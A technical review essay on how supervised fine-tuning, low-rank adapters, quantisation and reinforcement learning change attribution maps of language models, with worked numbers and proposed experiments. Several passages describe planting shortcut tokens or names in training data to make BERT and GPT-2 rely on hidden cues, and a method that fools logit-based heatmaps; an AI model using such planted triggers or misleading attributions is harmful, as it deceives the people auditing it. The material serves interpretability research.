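At first, the context-critical examples have a much higher loss, so they dominate the gradient. Once the model gets them right, the other examples dominate the gradient, and more attention to the subject lowers their loss further.

With small training steps, attention in this example would settle at about 0.75, where the pushes balance, and not fall back. The formal proof shows that a reversal can happen over two successive updates at a suitably chosen learning rate, but it doesn't predict a slow decline over hundreds of steps. Another of the paper's results may explain a slow decline better. When the value matrix also trains, the model starts to memorise the answers to context-critical examples. It can gradually answer these from memory, which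 would move the balance towards the subject.

None of the remedies worked everywhere. Filtering lowered the benchmark scores and is hard to apply to datasets that don't separate the context from the question. Adding counterfactual examples to Alpaca helped on biographies, which resemble the added data, but not on quotations, and it lowered SQuAD accuracy from 76 to 62 percent. Training only the query and key matrices, which control attention, helped on world events but not on biographies or quotations.

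Later work by Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), *Rewired or Gated?*, suggests that the wording of the context matters a lot. They compared base models with the released instruction-tuned versions, presenting each false fact either in one blunt sentence ("Lionel Messi plays basketball") or in a coherent passage with supporting details. The table gives the percentage of prompts in which the model followed the false context.

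| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

The tuned models rejected unsupported claims far more often but still mostly followed the passages. Rejecting a blunt falsehood is reasonable, and in some cases the tuned models gave neither answer, so not all of the drop in answers that follow the context reflects answering from memory. Released models have usually also had other training after SFT, so SFT may not explain the whole change. Largely the same attention heads handled the conflict between context and memory before and after tuning, but the strength of their effects changed.

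Other results also limit how far the inversion generalises. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models followed a single context at least 94 percent of the time, even when they were highly certain of the original fact, as long as the prompt didn't explicitly call on their own knowledge. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that conflicts between the context and a model's memory have little effect on tasks that need little knowledge.

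All of this evidence is behavioural, because the researchers counted answers and did not compute attribution maps. Goyal and colleagues also measured attention to the context, averaged over all layers, and found that it rose and fell too. They draw no causal conclusion from this, because tokens mix across layers.

The inversion would matter most for a map when the context and the model's memory agree, because the answer is then the same either way and its accuracy doesn't show which source the model used. Suppose the evidence in a 100-word passage has an ablation score of 2.0 and each other word has a noise score of 0.01. If fine-tuning reduces the evidence's score to 0.05, its share falls from 67 to 5 percent and the normalised entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.99. The raw total also falls, from 2.99 to 1.04, which shows that the map spread because the evidence's score fell, not because other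 words' scores rose. But if the map also covers the question, the subject ("Thailand") might gain a high score, and the map could be as concentrated as before, on a different word.

One could test this explanation by ablating the evidence at successive checkpoints. The resulting drop in the answer's log-probability should shrink late in training, while the probability of the answer without the passage rises. The effect should be much weaker for facts the model cannot know. In an example from Goyal and colleagues, Einstein and an unknown Emmy both play the violin. Late in training, removing the sentence about Emmy should still lower the answer's log-probability far more than removing the one about Einstein.

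### Relying on cues scattered over the prompt

A model can also read the prompt and still rely on the wrong parts of it. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 examples of factual associations. Each kind of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, had its own sentence template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The researchers then varied the wording and swapped templates between kinds of facts. The accuracies for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, were:

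| Wording | Usual template | Template from another domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Replacing words with their antonyms hardly affected accuracy, but using another domain's template cut it by more than half. The model had evidently learned to use the sentence's form as a cue. But grammar alone was not enough, since substituting random words with the same parts of speech ruined the result.

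No single word carries a cue like this, so if the model depends on it, a faithful map should give some score to many words in the sentence. The map would then be both spread out and correct. This is an inference from behaviour, because Shaib and colleagues did not compute maps. Different types of ablation could also produce very different maps of the same answer, because deleting a word breaks the template while replacing it with an antonym preserves it.

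To test whether attribution methods can find a shortcut, researchers plant one in the training data. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted special tokens into texts and set each text's label by a simple rule. Adding these texts made each training set 20 percent larger. A model trained on the mixture labelled new texts containing the shortcut with at least 99.7 percent accuracy, while a model trained on the original data got 50 percent, no better than chance. The inserted tokens must therefore have determined the first model's predictions, so a faithful map should rank them highest.

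For BERT, an older Google language model, the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top on long film reviews was:

| Method | One token | Token that counts only with another | Order of two tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
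| LIME, 3,000 ablations | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

(The rows for integrated gradients use logits. LIME fits a linear model to random ablations.)

The gradient norm did best here but did poorly on an LSTM, an older type of network, where gradient times input found all the single-token shortcuts. A method that found a simple shortcut also didn't always find a slightly more complex one. So when a map misses the evidence, the method may just be unsuited to the model.

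Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews containing a more natural cue. One actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. Although the names appeared in only 0.3 percent of the training reviews, inserting the misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. A few late attention heads responded strongly to the names, and disabling such heads reduced the effect from 30 points to 6.

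The researchers used this finding to build an attribution method that multiplies each attention weight in the selected heads by the label information it carries. Their method and LIME separated the planted names from random ones better than integrated gradients did. On reviews without planted names, their method also produced maps with lower entropy than LIME and integrated gradients did.

These planted cues were names or one or two special tokens, so a model that relies on them should produce a map concentrated on the wrong word, not a spread-out one. Bastings and colleagues chose such cues because people would struggle to recognise even a simple grammatical rule from highlighted words. Testing whether shortcuts cause spreading would require a planted cue scattered across the context.

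In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), SFT questions about a person's profession used one fixed template with probability $\rho$ and a randomly chosen template otherwise. Stronger correlations harmed performance. To adapt this design, one could fine-tune the same base model on the same facts with several values of $\rho$, then compute attribution maps for identical prompts. If the shortcut spreads the maps, their entropy should rise with $\rho$.

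Ablation would need to remove the whole cue at once. In the linear model with five equal weights, removing one word lowers the log-probability by 0.011, while removing all five lowers it by 0.686, 12 times the sum of the five separate effects. Scattered reliance is confirmed if changing the whole template matters much more after fine-tuning than before, changing any one of its words matters little, and a placebo fine-tune without the correlation shows no such increase.

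High attribution scores on chat-template tokens are not enough to show that fine-tuning moved the model's reliance onto them. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) applied integrated gradients to the open model OLMoE-1B-7B on 120 questions. Template tokens held 36 percent of the absolute attribution, but much of that share was on the start marker, which acts as an attention sink.

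### Saturation: smaller gradients, same reliance

SFT raises the probability of the example tokens, and a gradient-based map can change for that reason alone. Let $z_k$ be the logit of vocabulary token $k$ and $y$ the target token. Then

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_k} = -p_k \ \text{ for } k \ne y .$$

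The derivative with respect to the target's own logit falls from 0.3 at $p_y = 0.7$ to 0.001 at $p_y = 0.999$. This is gradient saturation. The competitors' probabilities add up to $1-p_y$, so the gradient for an input embedding $x_i$ has the same factor throughout:

$$\nabla_{x_i} \log p_y = (1-p_y)\Big[\nabla_{x_i} z_y - \sum_{k \ne y} q_k \nabla_{x_i} z_k\Big], \qquad q_k = \frac{p_k}{1-p_y} .$$

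The expression in brackets is the gradient of the log-odds, $\log \frac{p_y}{1-p_y}$. For a single response token, the factor $1-p_y$ is the same for every input word, so it cancels when we convert the scores to shares. If three words have log-odds gradients of 3.0, 0.6 and 0.4, their shares are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10 at either probability. Saturation makes the raw scores 300 times smaller but doesn't directly spread the map, though it can do so indirectly in several ways.

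Numerical noise can reduce the relevant word's share of the attribution as the target's probability approaches 1. Suppose one word has a log-odds gradient of 3 and 99 others have 0, but a fixed error adds 0.0005 to each of the others' log-probability gradients. The relevant word's share falls from 0.95 at a target probability of 0.7 to 0.06 at 0.999. Ordinary rounding errors are less harmful because they mostly shrink along with the gradients. Computing $1-p_y$ in low precision is a bigger risk. Just below 1, the 16-bit format bfloat16 has steps of about 0.004, so it rounds 0.999 to 1 and the target's term becomes zero.

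Fine-tuning can also spread the map by changing the weights $q_k$ on the competitor tokens, which changes what the target is compared with. Before fine-tuning, "roots" may be the only serious alternative to "leaves". If the word "plant" raises both logits equally, its score is zero. After fine-tuning, the remaining probability may be scattered over unrelated tokens, and "plant" now gets a positive score because it raises the logit of "leaves" more than theirs.

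Pooling attributions by taking absolute values before adding can magnify noise. In an embedding with 4,096 dimensions, errors of 0.0001 per dimension add up to 0.41 in absolute value, but if their signs are random and kept, they typically add up to about 0.006. Adding maps over several response tokens creates another problem, because each token's map is scaled by its own factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Suppose "leaves" depends on one of ten prompt words, and a stylistic word in the response depends equally on all ten. If both have a probability of 0.7, the prompt word that "leaves" depends on gets 55 percent of the summed map. If fine-tuning raises only the probability of "leaves" to 0.999, that share falls to 10 percent.

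Of these, pooling over response tokens probably matters most in practice. A fact that follows clearly from the context can reach a probability near 1 while choices of phrasing remain uncertain, in which case the sum over tokens mostly reflects the phrasing.

Yu, Wang and colleagues found the same kind of imbalance in training data attribution (*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, 2026). Cross-entropy gave little weight to confidently predicted tokens, even when they stated the fact in question. In one test with a simple gradient method, the standard score recovered 1 percent of the relevant training documents. Switching to log-odds raised this to 35 percent, and combining log-odds with keeping only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 100 percent. The experiment shows that the imbalance can be severe but doesn't measure its effect on input maps.

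*GAUGE* (2026) recommends using the logit as the target, which also avoids the factor. But adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this to make an image classifier's logit-based heatmaps highlight an irrelevant corner while its outputs stay the same. Such a shift doesn't change the cross-entropy, so the loss doesn't prevent it from drifting during fine-tuning. Log-odds avoid both problems, since a common shift cancels out and the factor is gone.

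### Integrated gradients and ablation under saturation

In the example below, the answer's logit lead is zero without evidence, and each mention of the evidence raises it by 8. The attribution scores are computed for the answer's log-probability.

| Method | Score of a single mention | Score of each of two mentions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input | 0.0027 | 0.0000009 |
| Ablation, one mention at a time | 0.693 | 0.0003 |
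| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.693 | 0.347 |

Ablation handles saturation well when the evidence appears once but misses evidence that appears twice. Integrated gradients divide the total effect between the mentions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists completeness among the method's properties, meaning that the scores add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline.

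Earlier experiments support using integrated gradients over plain gradients. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports that gradients in an LSTM language model were too small to interpret, while integrated gradients added up to roughly the prediction score. In one case, integrated gradients correctly credited the word "more" for the prediction "than", while the plain gradient gave "more" a slightly negative score. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) also found integrated gradients much more resistant to saturation than gradient times input, in networks whose workings the researchers had designed by hand.

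However, the saturated part of the path, where the output is close to its final value, still contributes to the scores. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) separates this part from the rest of the path. In image models, its scores added up to almost zero but were often larger in magnitude than those from the rest. If a fine-tuned language model reaches high confidence earlier on the path, more of its map could come from the saturated part.

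Switching the target from probability to log-probability can also change how integrated gradients ranks the words, but it doesn't change the ranking from plain gradients. At a single input, the gradients of the two targets differ only by a common factor. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path, and this factor changes along the path, so the rankings can differ. Nguyen measured a rank correlation of only 0.47 between them. Bastings and colleagues found that replacing logits with probabilities made a large difference only for integrated gradients. With the mask baseline, this replacement lowered the score for single planted tokens in film reviews from 0.99 to 0.80.

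Completeness can fail in practice, too. OLMoE sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, and the selection can change abruptly along the path. Even with 200 steps, the sum of the scores missed the true difference by a median of 47 percent. Keeping the selection fixed reduced the error to 17 percent.

If saturation caused a map to spread, $1-p$ should have fallen for the response tokens that carry the answer. Recomputing both checkpoints' maps with log-odds, one response token at a time, should remove most of the difference between them. Replacing all mentions of the evidence together should still change the log-odds about as much as it did before fine-tuning. If it changes them much less, the model's reliance has moved as well.

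## Full fine-tuning, low-rank adapters and reinforcement learning compared

Full fine-tuning and LoRA minimise the same loss, so a difference between their attribution maps must come from which weights can change or from the training settings. One study compares the maps directly and concludes that full fine-tuning produces more focused ones. It provides fairly good evidence that the maps differ, but only weak evidence that those from full fine-tuning are more focused.

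### Three ways to learn building rules

In *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales*, Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn written building regulations into Python scripts. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters in three ways (full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA) and computed attribution maps for 79 test rules by ablation. They removed one word at a time, skipping common words such as "the", and measured how much the log-probability of the whole target script fell.

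The researchers compared each pair of models by the cosine similarity of their attribution maps, which is near 0 if the scores are unrelated. The mean was 0.451 between QLoRA and LoRA, 0.293 between LoRA and full fine-tuning, and 0.288 between QLoRA and full fine-tuning. The maps from the two adapter methods are therefore more similar to each other than to those from full fine-tuning. This difference is unlikely to be due to the choice of rules (p < 0.001 in paired tests over the rules).

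The tests don't cover chance differences between training runs. The paper describes one model per method, and two LoRA runs with different seeds might also have a similarity of only 0.45. Without measuring the similarity between runs of the same method, it's hard to tell how much of the gap between 0.29 and 1 comes from the method.

### Are the maps of full fine-tuning more focused?

Cosine similarity between two maps doesn't show whether one is more spread out than the other. The eight-word map with shares of 0.70, 0.20 and six of 1/60 has a similarity of 0.48 to a completely even map, which is higher than any mean in the study. Its similarity to a copy with the top two scores moved to two other words is only 0.06, although both have the same entropy.

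The claim about focus is based on three coloured examples instead. In a rule about pumped drainage, the fully fine-tuned model's scores were concentrated on "pumping capacity" and "rainfall intensity", while the other two models' scores covered more words. A rule about shadow areas under buildings showed a similar contrast. In the third, about discharge pipes, all three models highlighted similar phrases, and only QLoRA's scores were clearly weaker. Three rules out of 79 can't establish a general pattern, and the paper reports no entropy or top-$k$ share.

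The colours can also make a weak map look spread out. For each rule, the highest score in any of the three maps sets the darkest shade for all three. Suppose three words score 10, 3 and 1 in one model and 4, 1.2 and 0.4 in another. Each word has the same share of the total in both, but the second map has no dark word, so a reader could easily conclude that no word stands out.

Another problem is that the rules' titles repeat their main phrases, and "pumping capacity" appears three times in the drainage rule. One-word ablation removes only one mention at a time, so if the model can use any of the three, all of them may get low scores. A model that learned to use only one mention would have a more focused map, without necessarily understanding the rule better.

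Full fine-tuning also did better on the task. Its scripts were closest to the reference scripts for all five 3B models tested, with one exception on one of the two measures, and QLoRA's were the furthest. The more diffuse maps may therefore come from models that had learned the task less well. Shi and colleagues suggest something similar, attributing the diffuse maps to possible uncertainty. But the adapters may have needed different settings. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA is more sensitive than full fine-tuning to the learning rate, and the building-rule paper doesn't report the learning rate it used.

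Finally, there is no map of the model before fine-tuning. With invented values for normalised entropy, the same gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning could mean three different things:

| Base model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.60 | LoRA spread the maps |
| 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.60 | Full fine-tuning concentrated them |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.60 | Both concentrated them, full fine-tuning more |

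The second row is quite plausible, because models tuned with LoRA tend to stay closer to the base model. In that case, the study would be evidence against the idea that fine-tuning spreads attribution maps.

A decisive repeat would measure the entropy, top-$k$ share and raw total of every map, and include the untrained model as a reference. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) includes untrained models when comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning, but it compares classification accuracy rather than maps. The untrained model should be tested at both full precision and 4 bits, to separate the effect of rounding from that of training. Each method would need at least three seeds and its own tuned learning rate, and the comparison should use checkpoints with the same validation loss.

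This comparison would take little computation. Three methods with three seeds each, plus two untrained models, make 11 models. If each rule has 50 scored words, running 79 rules through all 11 models would take about 44,000 forward passes.

### Does a larger model have sharper maps?

Shi and colleagues also compared LLaMA 3B, Mistral 7B and Mistral-Small 22B, all trained with QLoRA. They used only 15 rules because of the computation involved. The mean cosine similarity was 0.355 between the 3B and 7B models, 0.208 between 7B and 22B, and 0.156 between 3B and 22B.

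In a rule about access roads for fire engines, the 3B model's scores were spread over many words, while both larger models gave "perimeter" by far the highest score. In a rule about car parks, only the 22B model strongly emphasised "2.2 metres", the required headroom. These examples fit the idea that larger models have sharper maps, but again no measure of spread is given. This time each model has its own colour scale, so the shades show relative scores within a map, not their absolute size.

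Size is also confounded with model family, since the smallest model is a LLaMA and the other two are Mistrals. Family can't be the whole explanation, because the 7B Mistral resembles the 3B LLaMA more than it resembles the other Mistral. The researchers had already trained Qwen models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same task, and maps of those four would test the effect of size much more cleanly.

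Script quality stopped improving at about 7B, so the 22B model's typical quality scores were no better, but its maps differed. For example, it gave a high attribution score to a rule's number, "4.3.11d". Shi and colleagues see this as a sign of better association. The score could also be high because the script contains the number, or because the number prompts the model to recall a script from its weights. Swapping in another rule's number and checking which parts of the script become less probable would help distinguish these explanations.

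Attention weights also seem to change more in small models. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each head's attention before and after full fine-tuning. The layer averages were roughly 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0 to 1 in Llama-2-7B. A divergence of 7 means the weights shrank by a factor of about 1,100, as a geometric mean weighted by the base model's attention. An attention sink moving from one token to another could produce such a value with little effect on the output, so the figure doesn't show that small models' attribution maps change as much. The two models also belong to different generations, so size may not explain the difference.

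### What low-rank training does to the weights

Even if a repeat confirmed a difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning, it would still need an explanation. One candidate is the structure of the update. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple terms, its singular value decomposition:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top} .$$

Each term takes the component of the incoming vector along one direction, $v_i$, scales it by $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along another direction, $u_i$. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared these directions before and after training. Full fine-tuning mostly made small changes to existing strong directions. LoRA added strong new directions that resembled none of the original ones, which the researchers call intruder dimensions.

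In LLaMA2-7B, intruder dimensions appeared at ranks up to at least 256. At rank 2,048 on mathematics, the model had none, and the update looked much like one from full fine-tuning. Low rank therefore seems to be part of the cause, although the learning rate and the scaling constant $\alpha$ also matter.

An intruder dimension could spread an attribution map across the context, though Shuttleworth and colleagues didn't compute such maps. At position $j$, the intruder dimension adds $\sigma (v^{\top} x_j)\, u$. If $v$ responds to something that most tokens have in common, most positions contribute a little. Suppose one relevant token contributes 1.0 and nine others contribute nothing. If the intruder dimension adds 0.1 at all ten positions, the relevant token's share falls from 1 to 0.55. If $v$ responds only to the relevant token, the map stays concentrated.

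The study also includes an intervention that could test this. The researchers multiplied the strength of the top intruder dimension in each matrix by a factor $\lambda$:

$$W_\lambda = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\, u_i \sigma_i v_i^{\top} .$$

In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics with rank 256, setting $\lambda = 0.3$ lowered test accuracy by only 0.1 percent but reduced forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on pretraining text, by a third. Recomputing the attribution maps at several values of $\lambda$ would show whether intruder dimensions spread them across the context. Task accuracy hardly depends on these dimensions, so I expect any effect to be larger on text unlike the fine-tuning data.

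Full fine-tuning also changes parts of the model that adapters usually don't. In a reinforcement-learning experiment, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that LoRA's total weight change was about a seventh of full fine-tuning's, and that LoRA left the embedding and output layers unchanged. In gradient times input, full fine-tuning can therefore change both the gradient and the input embeddings, while LoRA without adapters on the embeddings can change only the gradient.

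### Where the adapters have their effect

A smaller weight change doesn't necessarily mean a smaller change in the map, because the effect depends on where in the model the weights change. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) trained rank-8 adapters for Qwen2.5-0.5B on four instruction datasets, adapting only the query, key and value matrices of the attention layers. They then disabled one component at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's top token changed.

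Feedforward blocks accounted for 58.4 percent of the measured effect and attention blocks for 41.6 percent. The feedforward blocks had no adapters, but they transform and pass on the output of the adapted attention layers. These percentages don't isolate the adapters' effect, because disabling a whole block also removes what the base model did there. A second experiment, which replaced a block's output with its value from a run without adapters, also showed that feedforward blocks carried much of the effect.

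The value adapters accounted for about 46 percent of the attention effect, and the query and key adapters for about 27 percent each. Value adapters don't directly change the attention weights in their own layer, so a map made from raw attention could easily miss nearly half of that effect.

The important layers also varied between datasets. Only the model's first three layers were among the seven most important for all four datasets. "LoRA" therefore covers several different treatments, and a comparison of maps should state which matrices and layers have adapters. Zuo and colleagues didn't include full fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether it works through different layers.

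For full fine-tuning, *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* estimated the importance of each connection between components from gradients and checked the estimates by replacing activations. The 400 most important connections were enough to preserve at least 90 percent of task performance. But the most important layers were often not the ones that had changed most, so the size of the weight changes is probably a poor guide to differences between maps.

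### The effect of 4-bit weights

QLoRA adds rounding to the low-rank update, and rounding alone can change attribution. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, applied integrated gradients to internal neurons on a set of yes-or-no questions. They counted the neurons whose scores came within 20 percent of the top score for at least one input:

| Model | 16-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
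| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2 | 966 | 1,104 |
| Qwen 3B | 4,693 | 4,942 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,280 | 1,393 |
| Qwen 7B | 4,111 | 3,765 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,113 |

The count rose in three models and fell in two, so rounding doesn't consistently spread attribution over more neurons. The count covers neurons in three selected layers, not input words, and the models had no QLoRA training after the rounding.

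*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) reports that quantization made word-importance scores less faithful on average, especially in smaller models. The models generated these scores themselves when prompted, so the drop may reflect a poorer ability to describe their own reasoning rather than a change in which words they used.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

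In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. The reward usually depends only on the response, so like the SFT loss, it doesn't measure which prompt words the model used.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning can have the same loss. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple path-finding task. If a correct path earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and nothing penalises drift from the starting model, the basic policy-gradient loss equals the SFT loss on the correct paths the model has just generated. The methods differ in their training data, which in reinforcement learning keep changing as the model explores.

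Wang and colleagues also tracked attention in a one-layer, one-head transformer. Each prompt named a start and a target in a network of 100 nodes, and the model had to write a path between them. Attention to the target peaked quickly during SFT and then slowly declined, though it remained dominant. It kept rising during reinforcement learning, and ended above 95 percent when the algorithm was Q-learning.

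The decline resembles the rise and fall in attention to the context that Goyal and colleagues found during instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues suspect overfitting to the fixed SFT data. The model has only one layer, so tokens have not yet mixed and the attention weight refers to the target token. But the model is tiny, the task is artificial, and the evidence concerns attention, not attribution.

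Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, compared the methods in a full-sized model, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, on the same school-level mathematics questions. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, which samples several responses to a question and favours those that score above the group's average. For SFT, the model imitated solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a larger reasoning model. The accuracies were:

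| Benchmark | Before | GRPO, one pass | SFT, one pass | SFT, three passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

SFT also changed the weights roughly 40 to 50 times as much as GRPO did. The normalised difference from the original matrices was between 0.04 and 0.07 after SFT and about 0.001 after GRPO. But SFT's learning rate was 50 times as high (0.00005 against 0.000001). With the optimisers usually used for language models, step size is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so this setting alone could account for most of the gap. Rajani and colleagues call it an important confound. They tried higher rates for GRPO, but training became unstable.

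Both methods changed the query and key matrices most, which suggests that both redirected attention. But redirecting attention was not enough to learn the task. When the researchers trained only those matrices with SFT, accuracy on MATH-500 was 0.34, slightly below the original model's. They did not compute attribution maps, so it is unknown whether the larger weight changes after SFT came with more spread-out maps.

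### Sharper gradient maps in image models

The clearest visual contrast between SFT and a preference-based method comes from models that answer questions about images. In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which they treat as a form of reinforcement learning. DPO trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one, $y^c$, relative to the rejected one, $y^r$. Both methods started from the same model and used 20,000 examples.

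The researchers computed the gradient of each training loss with respect to the image features and mapped its size across the image. The gradients were scattered with SFT but concentrated on the regions relevant to the question with DPO. The researchers showed this only in example images and did not measure the spread.

These maps also show something different from an attribution map of an answer. They show where the training loss would push the image features, and the two losses have different targets. For image features $A$, the DPO gradient is

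$$\nabla_A \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -c\,\big[\nabla_A \log \pi(y^c) - \nabla_A \log \pi(y^r)\big],$$

where $c$ is a positive number that depends on how strongly the model already prefers $y^c$. Whatever affects both responses equally cancels out. In one example, about curtains, the two responses share their first twelve words and then describe the curtains differently. The shared words contribute nothing to the DPO gradient, but they do contribute to the SFT gradient.

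Suppose the gradients for four image regions are (3, 2, 2, 2) for the preferred response and (−1, 2, 2, 2) for the rejected one. The first region accounts for a third of the total in the SFT map and all of it in the DPO map, even if both maps come from the same model. The contrast could therefore come entirely from the choice of loss. Computing both maps for both trained models would separate this effect from a real change in the models.

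Song and colleagues did find a difference between the trained models in other tests. They detached the image encoder and trained a small classifier to identify the object in each part of an image. Encoders trained with DPO did better than those trained with SFT, by 1.08 percentage points in one case. In a separate experiment with GRPO, the advantage was 1.83 points. Reinforcement learning thus seems to have made the image features slightly more precise about location. DPO training also used the rejected responses, which SFT did not.

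### How far this carries over to text

The cancellation in the DPO gradient applies to text as well. A developer can use it without reinforcement learning by mapping the difference in log-probability between two responses instead of the log-probability of one. For the photosynthesis question, comparing "leaves" with "roots" would remove the influence of words that support both answers equally. The map may look sharper, but it shows only which words affect the choice between those two answers.

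The finding about image features is harder to apply to a text-only model, which has no separate image encoder to improve. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning attend more to the image while reasoning than instruction-tuned models do, mainly in the middle and later layers. This shift from text towards an image doesn't show whether attention within a text would become more selective.

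*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) provides some attention evidence from text. After reinforcement learning for instruction following, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct attended more to the words that state an instruction's constraints and less to irrelevant words. The comparison was with another reinforcement-learning method, so it doesn't show an advantage over SFT.

A direct test in text would start three training runs from the same model and the same questions. One would use SFT on another model's solutions, one SFT on the model's own correct solutions, and one reinforcement learning. The original model and the three trained models would score the same fixed responses to produce ablation maps. If the second and third runs gave similar maps, the source of the solutions would matter more than the training algorithm, and developers could get much of the benefit by choosing SFT data differently.

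## Adding a penalty on the attribution map

Neither the SFT loss nor a reward for good responses depends on which prompt words the model used. An attribution penalty adds a term that does. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, write the general objective as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \Omega\big(\Phi(\theta, x)\big).$$

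Here $\Phi$ is the attribution map of input $x$, $\Omega$ reduces the map to a single number, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that number. Any differentiable attribution method works. Most experiments so far have used classifiers, not models that generate free text.

### Punishing scores on irrelevant words

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, punish gradients on inputs that someone has marked as irrelevant:

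$$\Omega = \sum_{d} \Big( A_d\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d} \sum_{k} \log \hat{y}_k \Big)^2 .$$

$A_d$ is 1 for a marked input and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant inputs rather than enlarge those of relevant ones, because even a relevant input should have a small gradient when the prediction is far from changing.

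The inner sum over all classes prevents the model from shrinking the penalty just by becoming more confident. Without the sum, the saturation factor $1-p$ would make a squared penalty 10,000 times smaller when the right answer's probability $p$ rose from 0.9 to 0.999, even if the model relied on the marked words as much as before. With two classes, the sum replaces that factor with $1-2p$, which stays close to −1 for a confident model. For a single token from a language model, log-odds would serve the same purpose.

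To test the penalty, the researchers added a grey patch to a corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. The shade of the patch encoded the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small network trained on these images got 55 percent right, compared with 96 percent on ordinary digits. Penalising the gradients on the patches brought accuracy back to the ordinary level. In another experiment, with small coloured images, 50 marked examples (0.2 percent of the data) were enough to make the network switch to a different rule, as long as every training batch included some of them. None of the tests with marked inputs used text.

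Choosing $\lambda$ is hard because validation data often contain the same shortcut as the training data, so validation accuracy can favour a model that uses the shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ until the two terms of the loss are about equal. With a much larger $\lambda$, the network hardly learns the task.

### Matching the words people mark

A second option is to pull the whole map towards words that people marked as relevant. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) does this with a Kullback–Leibler divergence,

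$$\Omega = \sum_i r_i \log \frac{r_i}{p_i},$$

where $r_i$ is word $i$'s share of the human marks and $p_i$ is its share of the attribution. The penalty applies only to posts labelled as harmful, presumably because other posts have no offending words to mark. The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 10 and chose by validation score, which is the procedure Ross and colleagues warn about.

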